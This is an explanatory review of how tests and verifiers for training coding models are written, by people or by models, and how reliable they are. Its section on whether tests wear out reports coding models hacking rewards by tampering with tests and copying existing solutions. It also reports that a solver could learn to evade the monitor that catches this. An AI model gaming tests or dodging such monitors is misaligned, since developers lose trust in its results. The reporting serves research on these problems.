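The team thinks human-written tests alone aren't feasible for large programs built from a written specification, because a thorough suite could need hundreds of test cases. It tried an evaluator that wrote its own checklist and tested the program against it. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the evaluator, the program it ranked first out of up to four also did best on the projects' original tests in 70.4% of cases. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 9,139 examples chosen by an evaluator scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples. Training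 on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so more data helped at least as much as choosing the examples.

People can also supply judgements without writing tests. The team collected conversations between Alibaba's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's work. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training that used these labels reached 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for training that only imitated the assistant's side of the conversations. The feedback took little extra work because the engineers were doing their normal jobs. However, the labels reflect whether users seemed satisfied, and users can be satisfied with code that has a bug they missed.

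### Whether tests wear out

Human-written tests are a weaker investment because they don't keep working as the solver improves. ChinaTalk says that environments lose value as models become more capable, and that a developer who waits long enough might as well have a model like GPT-6 Astra build them. The Qwen team makes the stronger claim that no fixed reward can stay effective as the solver keeps improving.

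Its main evidence comes from reward hacking in repository tasks. After the team removed some obvious shortcuts from the environments, attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average. But in 4.3% of attempts the solver searched for an existing solution, and those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The tests check only the final code, so they can't distinguish a fix the solver wrote from one it found.

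The team therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt, including the commands the solver ran and the files it opened. If the record matches a known pattern of cheating, the monitor reduces the reward. During training, a reviewing agent regularly checks a sample of attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. Adding the first two rows gives the third.

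| Attempts | Training without the monitor | Training with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests but flagged as hacking | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight points with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of unflagged passes dropped sharply.

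However, the monitor that counted the hacking also shaped the training. A solver could score well by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses, and only an independent check could tell these apart. A flagged attempt may also contain a fix that the solver could have written without help. Part of the 20-point rise in unflagged passes could therefore come from changed habits rather than greater skill.

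The team saw a similar problem with web pages. When a judge scored the code and fixed screenshots, the solver learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. When the judge scored recordings of the pages in use, code length stayed stable and the test scores were higher.

These are useful examples of rewards that failed under training, but they all involve Qwen's own models, several of them internal versions, and some of the benchmarks are internal too. They can't establish that every fixed reward will fail. In the small problem about even numbers, a suite with all 100 inputs would reject any program that gets one of them wrong, however capable the solver, as long as the solver couldn't interfere with the tests or look up the answers. The suite would eventually stop being useful for training because the solver would pass every time, but its verdicts would still be right.

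The claim that human test-writing limits training is more plausible for repository tasks, where the tests cover only part of what the user wants and the solver has many ways to find information. Even there, the monitor left the tests unchanged, and a model did much of the search for new tricks. A reward may therefore need constant upkeep without people having to keep writing new tests.

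## Tests written with a stronger model

Developers can also have a capable model write the tests, often one stronger than the solver. How much human work this replaces depends on which parts of the task the model supplies.

| Arrangement | Task statement | Test inputs | Expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | People | Model | Programs that people wrote |
| Inputs and outputs | People, or a model adapting their material | Model | Model |
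| Whole task | Model | Model | Model |

The model may produce a good test suite for a problem it can't solve if it writes only the inputs, because human-written programs then supply the expected outputs. If it also writes the outputs, its wrong answers can become part of the reward.

### Inputs from a model, outputs from human programs

For HardTests, He and colleagues collected contest problems from 13 sites. Only 68% came with a human solution. The method couldn't use the rest, even with a better test writer, because it had no trusted program to compute the correct outputs for their tests.

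GPT-4o then wrote tests for the remaining problems. The small problem from the start, which asks whether w is the sum of two positive even numbers, shows what each step might produce:

1. GPT-4o reads the statement and a correct program, then writes a validity checker, like the validators that problem setters use. Here it would reject 0 and 101. If a problem has several right answers, GPT-4o also writes a function to compare outputs.
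2. It writes 10 small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the statement.
3. It writes a generator, a program that produces random inputs within the allowed ranges. He and colleagues run it 20 times.
4. If the outputs fall into categories such as YES and NO, it writes one generator for each category instead, and each runs 10 times. Otherwise, a problem where YES is rare might never get a test with that answer.
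5. It describes several flawed programs, works out what would break them, and writes generators for those inputs. A program that forgets the word "positive" would lead it to the input 2. For the tree problem, a program that walks up to the root from every node would lead it to a long chain.
6. The validity checker removes invalid inputs, and up to eight human programs run on the rest. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the inputs on which they agree become test cases, with the agreed outputs.

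The last step guards against human programs that are labeled correct but are wrong. GPT-4o writes generators because a model can't reliably type out a tree of 100,000 nodes, but a few lines of code can build one. Using the model cost an average of $0.23 per problem, and the finished collection has 26,600 problems with about 39 test cases each.

To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues ran them on programs whose official verdicts they could obtain. They compared HardTests with CodeContests and with TACO, an older collection whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The figures below are averages over four levels of difficulty, except those in the column for the hardest problems.

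| Tests | Precision, 7B model's programs | True positive rate, same programs | Precision, same programs, hardest problems | Precision, GPT-4o's programs | Precision, people's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% | 87.8% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% | 84.7% | 77.9% |
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| HardTests, without inputs aimed at flawed programs | 64.7% | 92.0% | 47.7% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
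| HardTests, complete | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% | 93.2% | 79.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the generators. Direct inputs alone were less precise than the older collections, and adding the other kinds of input led to almost no additional correct programs being rejected. TACO was slightly more precise than HardTests on human-written programs, but it rejected 19% of the correct ones, compared with 7% for HardTests. On the hardest problems, 44% of the 7-billion-parameter model's accepted programs were still wrong, partly because so few of its programs were correct.

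He and colleagues tried the tests in two kinds of training, rejection sampling and GRPO. In rejection sampling, a model makes several attempts at a problem and is then trained to imitate some of them, chosen using the tests. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 4,989 problems that it had both passed and failed. One copy learned from passing attempts, one from failing attempts and one from randomly chosen attempts. They also trained the model by GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. The table gives results on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

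| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Imitating failing attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Imitating random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Imitating passing attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| GRPO with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training by imitation lowered first-attempt accuracy in every case. Training on random attempts did more harm than training on failing ones, which the quality of the tests can't explain, so small differences here are probably noise. GRPO with HardTests raised first-attempt accuracy by less than one percentage point, or about one problem out of 105. The gain over ten attempts is more convincing, since the model solved about nine more problems than before training and about eight more than when trained with TACO's tests.

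### Improving on the first set of inputs

A validity checker can contain mistakes, and a model can miss the flaw that matters. Later methods address these weaknesses but still use human-written programs to produce the outputs.

*CodeContests+* uses the validity checker to correct the generator. One agent writes a generator and about 20 commands for running it, covering different input sizes and special cases. A second agent writes the validity checker. When an input breaks a rule, the checker reports which one, and the first agent revises its generator until every input passes. The checker must also accept the sample inputs in the problem statement, but no automatic step detects a rule that the second agent overlooked.

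The checkers also showed that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated test cases in CodeContests obeyed their problem's rules. Using 1.72 million labelled submissions, the paper found that the old tests rejected at least 90% of correct programs on more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, so almost no solver could earn a reward on those problems.

However, the new tests improved training only modestly. The paper compared the old and new tests by training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems with a variant of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised the score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. One likely reason the gains were small is that the worst of the old tests rejected nearly every attempt, so they seldom produced an update.

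HardTests has a model imagine flawed programs, but contest sites have plenty of real ones. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from submissions that pass the CodeContests+ tests but fail the official tests. An agent reads each program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes a generator for inputs that should make it fail. An attack succeeds only if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

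The agent first tries to break its own tools. It gives the validity checker an invalid input, which the checker should reject, and then a valid but unusual one, which it should accept. It fixes any failures and does the same with the program that compares outputs.

The new tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from about 85% to 96%, while the share of correct programs accepted stayed at about 96%. The improvement may be smaller on other programs, since the agent built its tests by trying to make wrong programs from the same collection fail. Shi and colleagues also report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the added tests did better on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the standard data, at every level of difficulty.

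*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* presents a method called RobustTests, which doesn't need real wrong submissions. A model writes faulty programs, and the method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. Given these nearly correct programs, the model writes tests to break them, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The method then groups tests that break the same programs and picks from different groups, so that the suite doesn't check for the same mistake many times.

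The paper compared several ways of writing tests by training Qwen3-32B on the same set of about 3,300 problems, with about 40 tests per problem.

| Test-writing method | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| A model writes tests directly, then corrects them with a reference solution | 65.75 |
| HardTests | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 |
| CodeContests-O, which revises tests after running correct and incorrect programs | 66.21 |
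| RobustTests, all-or-nothing reward | 67.84 |
| RobustTests, with some credit for passing part of the suite | 68.39 |

The 67.84 result is the fair one for comparing the tests themselves, because the other methods also used an all-or-nothing reward. The validity checkers rejected about 30% of the raw tests, but people who inspected the accepted tests found that about 10% of them were also invalid.

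In this comparison, HardTests did no better than tests a model wrote directly, although He and colleagues had found its generators far more precise. The strength of the solver may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues measured a precision of 42% for direct inputs on the weak model's programs but 81% on GPT-4o's, so a stronger solver can gain less from better tests. The experiment also used a new implementation of HardTests and limited the number of tests.

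Test inputs that take longer to run make it possible to reward programs for speed. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, wanted to train models to write fast programs, but the original CodeContests tests took an average of only 0.088 seconds, too short to time reliably. They had a model write 10 input generators per problem, took 15 inputs from each, and kept the inputs on which human solutions agreed. Removing unsuitable problems left 2,723 of the 12,275.

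With the usual reward for correctness, the added tests raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate from 43.5% to 46.9%. The benchmark included tests made by the same procedure, which may favour the model that trained with them. The share of attempts that were correct and faster than half of the human solutions rose only from 18.0% to 20.6%. Rewarding programs for ranking in the fastest 30% raised that share to 31.3% without reducing correctness. For this reward, human programs supply the standard for speed as well as the expected outputs.

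### Inputs and outputs from a model

Without a human solution, the model writing the tests has to work out the answers itself. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced an early large-scale version of this approach, using a model to turn existing code data into questions with test cases. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on these tests for only 80 steps and report gains of over 25% on an extended version of HumanEval and 6% on an extended version of MBPP.

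These tests can be correct and still too easy. He et al. used AceCoder's method to generate 16 tests for a problem about a cafeteria that sells meals made of a main dish and a side dish, but does not sell certain pairs. The program must print the price of the most expensive allowed meal. The problem allows up to 100,000 dishes of each kind, but none of the tests had more than five.

A slow program that tries every pair checks at most 25 meals in these tests, so it passes. At full size it would check 10 billion. He et al. think the model stays with small cases because it must write the answer along with the input. The model is also more likely to make a mistake on a larger case, and the filter then removes that test.

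One way around this is for the model to write a simple program that is slow but easy to get right, and to use its outputs as the expected answers. A 2023 method called ALGO does this, and He and colleagues tried it on a problem about matching two strings with missing letters. The model wrote a program that tries every possible letter in every gap. Its outputs were all correct, but it was practical only for strings of about 10 letters. Larger inputs can still expose programs that are too slow, even when nobody knows the right output.

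Another way to choose the expected outputs is by vote. *X-Coder* (2026) has several language models solve each problem, runs their programs on every test input and uses the most common output as the label. On problems from TACO, 94.7% of these labels were correct, but one wrong label is enough to make a suite reject a correct program. If errors were independent, 42% of suites with 10 tests would contain at least one wrong label (1 − 0.947¹⁰). The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on difficult problems.

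Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three programs each answer 80% of a set of YES-or-NO inputs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The vote is also always unanimous, so you can't use disagreements to find the wrong answers.

A vote is also likely to fail on the inputs that matter most. Suppose two of three models treat every even number as the sum of two positive even numbers. On the input 2, the majority answer is YES, which is wrong. If the developer instead requires all three answers to match, the suite will not include 2. Either way, the suite accepts a program that makes the same mistake.

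*rStar-Coder* (2025) also relies on agreement between generated solutions, and reports that this gives accurate outputs without a trusted solution. *CodeScaler* describes its procedure as more reliable than having one model check itself, but notes that it often discards difficult tests because the solutions don't agree on them.

### Whole tasks from a model

For KodCode, a dataset from 2025, a model writes the question and the solution together with the tests. According to *CodeScaler*, KodCode checks its tests against its own solutions and requires full branch coverage, which means that the tests must trigger every outcome of each decision in the solution's code.

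These checks can all succeed on a task that is wrong. Suppose the model writes the small problem about even numbers but overlooks the word "positive" when solving it:

- Its solution prints YES if w is even and NO otherwise.
- Its tests pair 8 with YES, 5 with NO and 2 with YES.
- The solution passes every test, and the tests run both branches of its code.

A correct program prints NO for 2 and fails the test. The model's solution and tests agree because they contain the same misreading. Full code coverage doesn't reveal the mistake, because the code has no branch for the case the model omitted. Asking the model to solve the problem again may reproduce the mistake, but a person or a different model that reads the statement correctly could catch it.

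*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared the verdicts of generated tests with those of tests that human experts wrote for the same tasks, using kappa, which is 0 when the verdicts agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The generated tests scored 0.07 against the experts' tests, while two groups of experts scored 0.77 against each other. The experts' score is somewhat inflated because the senior group started from the junior group's tests, but 0.07 is still very low. The paper describes generated tests as a shallow signal that often misses cases.

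Recent model reports describe several ways of generating tasks on a much larger scale. The safest is to start with working code. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting tasks from pull requests and adding new bugs to software in existing datasets. When a model breaks working code, it doesn't have to write a solution, because the original code is one. The model also writes the bug description, and that description may be unclear or misleading. The developers exclude the test files that trigger the bug, to stop the solver from taking shortcuts.

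More has to be invented for office assistant tasks, because they have nothing like a repository with tests. *Agent World Model* (2026) starts from a description of a scenario and a set of tasks. A model designs a database, fills it with sample data, writes the tools for reading and changing it, and then writes code to check each task. For an online shop, the task might be to cancel every unpaid order more than a week old. The code would then check whether exactly those orders had been cancelled in the database. If the code also required orders exactly a week old to be cancelled, it would reject an assistant that followed the instruction correctly.

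*AutoForge* (2025) generates a sequence of tool calls before it writes the task, so a solution exists as long as the sequence runs. The task statement still has to describe what the sequence does.

Trying out a task before training can catch some of these faults. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), three open models make six attempts at each generated task, using different programs that give them access to tools. Half of the attempts include hints, which may help distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones. Three judges then assess every attempt: the generated checking code, a language model that reads the record, and an agent that inspects the environment before and after. Disagreement among them can reveal a faulty check, but if the task statement is easy to misread, all three may make the same mistake.

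Some developers also use a model to grade attempts during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that build thousands of office environments and write tasks for them. Where a language model has to judge part of the result, the developers compare repeated judgements from the same model and from different models to find ambiguous criteria. The grader during reinforcement learning is a version of MiMo-V2.6 from an earlier stage of training, so it probably isn't stronger than the model it grades.

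### What people still supply

None of these arrangements removes people entirely.

| Work | Human material or labour that remains |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Problem statements, correct solutions, and a few examples of each kind of function for GPT-4o to imitate |
| *CodeContests+* | Problem statements, correct solutions, and labelled submissions for finding unreliable suites |
| Shi and colleagues | The same, plus wrong programs to attack and experts to repair some of the tools |
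| RobustTests | Problem statements and reference solutions |
| Chambon and colleagues | Problem statements, correct and wrong submissions, and the running times of human programs |
| Zeng and colleagues | Existing code data |
| *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) | Code snippets that inspire new problems, and templates from existing benchmarks |
| *AutoForge* | Descriptions of software tools |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Repositories, pull requests and existing datasets |

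Very little of the human work used here is test-writing. Contestants wrote their solutions to win contests, and programmers documented their tools so that others could use them. For contest problems, the scarce human contribution is now a correct solution. *CodeContests+* estimates that more than 100,000 problems have both a public statement and a correct solution, which is several times the size of HardTests but still a limited supply. Generating whole tasks avoids this limit, but leaves no independent solution to reveal a misreading of the problem.

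Some expert work remains even when the solutions exist. Shi and colleagues needed people to write or repair the validity checker or the comparison program in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for very difficult problems. For example, a problem statement might guarantee that a network has a route visiting every point exactly once, and checking this can be as hard as a contest problem. For the benchmark they built from the attacks, people also reviewed every repaired tool and a sample of 600 attacks. Experts may be needed for only a small share of problems, but that share is likely to be largest among the hardest problems, which are the most useful for training strong solvers.

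### Whether a solver can surpass the test writer

When human programs supply the expected outputs, the test writer doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. GPT-4o received a correct solution before it wrote the tests for HardTests. A solver that becomes better than GPT-4o still earns the reward for its correct programs, but its wrong programs may contain mistakes too subtle for the test writer to anticipate, so more of them may pass. Shi and colleagues argue that finding an input that breaks a program is often as hard as solving the original problem, which suggests that a weak test writer will eventually miss more mistakes as the solver improves.

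When the test writer also supplies the expected outputs and gets one wrong, for example by misreading the problem, a solver that answers correctly gets no reward. The solver may still become better than the writer, because it can learn from the problems the writer got right and apply that to the others. The training experiments with random errors suggest that occasional wrong verdicts mostly slow learning down. A misreading that recurs across many tasks is more dangerous, because the solver can get more reward by adopting it.

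The slow oracle can also let the solver surpass the model that writes the tests. That model may be able to write a program that tries every possibility, but not one fast enough for a contest. If it can also generate large inputs, a time limit will reward a solver that finds the faster method.

He and colleagues compared test writers by running their procedure with four models on 500 AtCoder problems. On easier problems, all four models wrote tests with nearly the same precision. The table gives the results for the hardest problems, with an older method for comparison.

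| Method and test writer | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests with Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| HardTests with Kimi K2 | 87.1% | 98.0% |
| HardTests with GPT-4o | 84.2% | 98.0% |
| HardTests with Qwen3-Coder | 76.8% | 98.8% |
| TACO's method with GPT-4 | 62.1% | 71.1% |

Precision varied by 16 points among the four models using the HardTests procedure, and all four did better than GPT-4 did with TACO's. Some of their advantage over GPT-4 may come from the models rather than the procedure, since GPT-4 is the oldest of the five. The choice of model mattered more in Shi and colleagues' attacks on specific programs, where success rates ranged from 10% to 65%.

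He and colleagues didn't train solvers on the four sets of tests, so their comparison can't show how much a better test writer improves the solver, or whether the solver overtakes the writer. To find out directly, researchers could train the same solver on the same problems, once with tests from a weak writer and once with tests from a strong one, then compare each trained solver with the model that wrote its tests.

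## How reliably models write tests

A weak model can write good tests for a strong solver only if writing a test is easier than doing the task. For some tasks it clearly is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

Programming contests offer a similar advantage, because an oracle must be correct but can be slow. *ALGO* (2023), the method behind the slow program for matching strings with missing letters, relies on this. He et al. report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write that program but couldn't solve the problem directly. The program is slow because any of seven letters can fill each gap, so ten gaps allow 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations.

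Judging a finished solution also seems easier than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. Human annotators decided which steps were right. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right when solving. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that approved every step would get the same score for judging as for solving.

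### Accepting every valid solution

Writing a test is harder than judging because the writer must decide what to check before seeing any attempts. The test must accept every valid solution and reject everything else, whereas a solver needs to find only one valid solution.

A test is easy to write if a short rule describes the valid solutions, such as "two positive even numbers that add up to 8". *Solvita* (2026) gives its test-writing model one template for contest problems with a single right answer and another for problems with several.

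No short rule describes every patch that fixes a bug. Even when a computer can check the result with certainty, someone has to state what it should check. *VeriBench* tested coding agents on writing programs and proving them correct in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Writing the specification, which states what to prove, was at least as much of a bottleneck as finding the proof.

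*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with test-writing on the same programs, 1,560 correct and 904 wrong, collected for HumanEval's 164 exercises. Each model judged the programs one at a time, and separately wrote a test suite for each exercise from its description. The table gives the F1 score for both jobs, which combines precision and the true positive rate into one number. The best possible score is 1.

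| Model | F1 when judging programs | F1 of its test suites | Correct programs its suites accept | Wrong programs its suites reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 33% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.85 | 0.31 | 19% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.74 | 0.44 | 29% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 42% | 97% |

Most of the bad suites contained wrong expected outputs. Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong output in the 14-billion-parameter model's suites with the one a reference solution gave. The share of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected 95% of wrong programs. The suites that still rejected the reference solution all required errors for inputs not mentioned in the exercise. The model had chosen useful inputs but couldn't reliably work out the correct outputs, which supports the division of labour in HardTests,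 where a model writes the inputs and human programs supply the outputs.

These models are old and wrote their test suites without reasoning first. Reasoning cut the difference in F1 between judging and test-writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus, but it didn't help GPT-5.1.

### VerifierBench

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 more recent models on 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 tasks, the solver has to call the right software functions with the right details. In 80, it has to leave an environment, such as a shop's database, in the right state. The other 47 are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

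For each task, an agent gets the instruction and environment that a solver would get, and writes a program that returns pass or fail. It can try out drafts on solutions that it makes up. Yin and colleagues then run the finished verifier on hidden cases, 4,993 in all:

| Hidden cases | Right verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Pass | 222 |
| Valid solutions with cosmetic changes | Pass | 840 |
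| Valid solutions that use another method or path | Pass | 504 |
| Ordinary errors, such as a missing step | Fail | 2,629 |
| Attacks, such as a faked success message | Fail | 798 |

The researchers labelled each case when they made it. Since both their labels and the original benchmarks' verifiers could be wrong, they audited the two together with six checks:

1. They ran the original verifier on every case and settled any disagreement with the label by going back to the task's requirements.
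2. They repeated the runs from the same starting state, to make sure that the verdicts didn't change.
3. They traced every recorded verdict to the exact case and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. They looked for cases in the same task that gave the verifier identical information but had opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the cases would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
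6. They altered one check at a time in the original verifiers, 1,410 times in total, and confirmed that at least one case then got a different verdict.

They began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original verifiers were faulty. For 35 of these, the fault was that the program that read the test results for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, counted skipped tests as passes. The audit can't guarantee that the remaining labels are correct, because a label and an original verifier can agree and both be wrong.

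The score is

true positive rate + true negative rate − 100,

with both rates in percent and averaged over tasks. A verifier that always accepts or always rejects scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. If every verifier returns a verdict, this is the gap J between the true and false positive rates, multiplied by 100. Seven of the 19 models show the range of results:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
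|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions (21% to 70%) than at rejecting invalid ones (79% to 96%).

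These scores come from running the models in the same harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, where its 66.2 was the highest score of all. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in OpenAI's Codex, scoring 26.2 instead of 52.9. The harnesses also used different reasoning settings, and each model wrote only one scored verifier per task in each harness, so small differences in rank mean little.

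The type of task mattered at least as much as the model:

| Type of task | Valid solutions accepted, average of 19 models | Invalid solutions rejected, average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| State of an environment | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Bug fixes | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

The best models can therefore write fairly good checks for bug fixes, but no model does well on tasks that change the state of an environment. The high rejection rates are also weaker evidence of skill than they look, because a verifier that rejects every case in its task gets a perfect score on invalid solutions without being able to distinguish them from valid ones. In records for nine of the models, such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections.

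### Why the agents' own tests missed the errors

GPT-6 Astra wrote one of the useless verifiers. The task was to handle a bank customer who wanted to close a credit card, by submitting an application for another card and recording the reason for the closure. To catch unrelated changes to the account, the model listed the permitted operations and had the verifier reject any solution that used others. The list omitted a query that reads the customer's past disputes, though the bank's rules allow this query and it changes nothing. All nine valid hidden solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them all.

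The agent tried to test the verifier on a solution that should pass, but the test failed because the agent had already used its 20 allowed runs in the task's environment. It submitted the verifier anyway and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete. Even a successful test would have missed the error, because the agent's own solution didn't include the disputes query.

An agent-written verifier for a bug in Django, a web framework, passed its self-tests but rejected valid patches. It rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop solvers from tampering with the tests. The agent's sample fix passed because it changed a different file, `query.py`. All four valid hidden patches failed because they changed an ordinary source file named `__init__.py`. More tests with fixes in `query.py` would not have revealed the problem, since the agent made the same assumption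 in the verifier and in its tests.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers to rules that the task didn't justify. In eight cases, the agent tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. In the other eight, it never saw a valid solution pass. The researchers chose these examples to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found a similar problem with contest programs, where models' solutions did much better on tests the models wrote than on AtCoder's official ones. The shared assumptions let wrong programs pass in this case, whereas they made correct solutions fail in the banking and Django tasks.

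Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort didn't substantially improve its overall score, which rose by 0.5 points in the common harness and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. At the higher effort, the agent in the common harness used up its permitted runs on 77 of the 127 tasks that allowed them, compared with 4 at low effort. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for the final verifier and testing it on solutions that differ in ways the task permits, but they haven't measured whether this helps.

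Another safeguard is to discard any verifier that rejects a solution known to be correct. When Chen and colleagues did this with HumanEval test suites, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5–39% of the suites were left. The same check would have caught the banking verifier if a correct solution had been available.

### Training with a verifier that rejects everything

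If three of a solver's eight attempts at the banking task are correct, the faulty verifier still rejects all eight, so every reward equals the average and GRPO makes no update. The solver uses computing time on the task but learns nothing from it, no matter how many attempts it makes.

The mistaken rule does different damage if some correct attempts comply with it. Suppose two of the three correct attempts look up the customer's disputes, and the verifier accepts only the third, which doesn't. Training then reinforces the third attempt and treats the other two like the five wrong ones, so the solver learns to avoid a permitted query.

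In one set of verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the 222 tasks, 123 accepted every valid hidden solution, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. A developer who dropped the tasks that the solver never completed would probably remove most of those 76. If this filter removed all 76, 84% of the remaining verifiers would accept every valid hidden solution. However, it would also remove tasks that are merely difficult. As with the SWE-Gym tasks, it would keep the more harmful errors, which here come from the 23 verifiers that accepted only some valid solutions.

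### Veritas

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, published in November, tried to improve the verifiers by changing the harness instead of the model. Three of them also worked on VerifierBench. They identify three reasons why coding agents write poor verifiers, and add a remedy for each:

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the task's starting environment, but the verifier will later see something else, such as a conversation and a database after the attempt. | A header lists exactly what the verifier will see. If the database can settle a question, it overrides anything said in the conversation. The verifier doesn't check requirements that none of this evidence can settle. |
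| Some requirements come from the rules of a field and don't appear in the task. | A library of 19,603 rules from areas such as finance, law and airlines, in which the agent looks up the relevant ones. |
| The agent can't debug the verifier on real attempts, because none exist yet. | Nine writing principles, such as checking results instead of methods, using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and always delivering a working file. |

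The header's rule about databases mattered in a banking task where the solver had to verify a customer's identity. In one attempt, the customer gave her date of birth, but the database had no record that she had been verified. An agent without the remedies wrote a verifier that accepted the conversation as proof. With the remedies, the verifier required the database record and correctly rejected the attempt.

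In one airline booking example, a silver member wanted her full free baggage allowance, which was one bag. Without the library, Claude Code looked at existing bookings of the same fare, found no bags on any of them, and wrote a verifier that required zero. With the library, it found a rule showing that the allowance depends on membership and worked out the right number.

The complete system, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues call Veritas, combines an open harness, OpenCode, with the three remedies. They used kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) to measure how well its verdicts agreed with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers, and counted missing verdicts as wrong. All the harnesses in this table ran the same model, GLM-5.2.

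| Benchmark | Tasks | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The remedies raised OpenCode's agreement by 0.04 to 0.22. Its lead over the best ordinary harness is only 0.03 to 0.08, which is uncertain because two runs of Claude Code alone on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. The developers had also used the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks to design the remedies. The gains of 0.13 and 0.07 over OpenCode on the other two benchmarks are better evidence because those benchmarks were added after the design was final.

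The writing principles seem to be essential. Without them, agreement on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, far below OpenCode alone, because the agent used the extra information to add checks that rejected correct attempts. Removing the library lowered agreement to 0.472, and removing the header lowered it to 0.726.

With two other models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat each vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex beat Veritas on the three benchmarks where they could be compared, so the remedies may matter less for a strong model in a harness designed for it.

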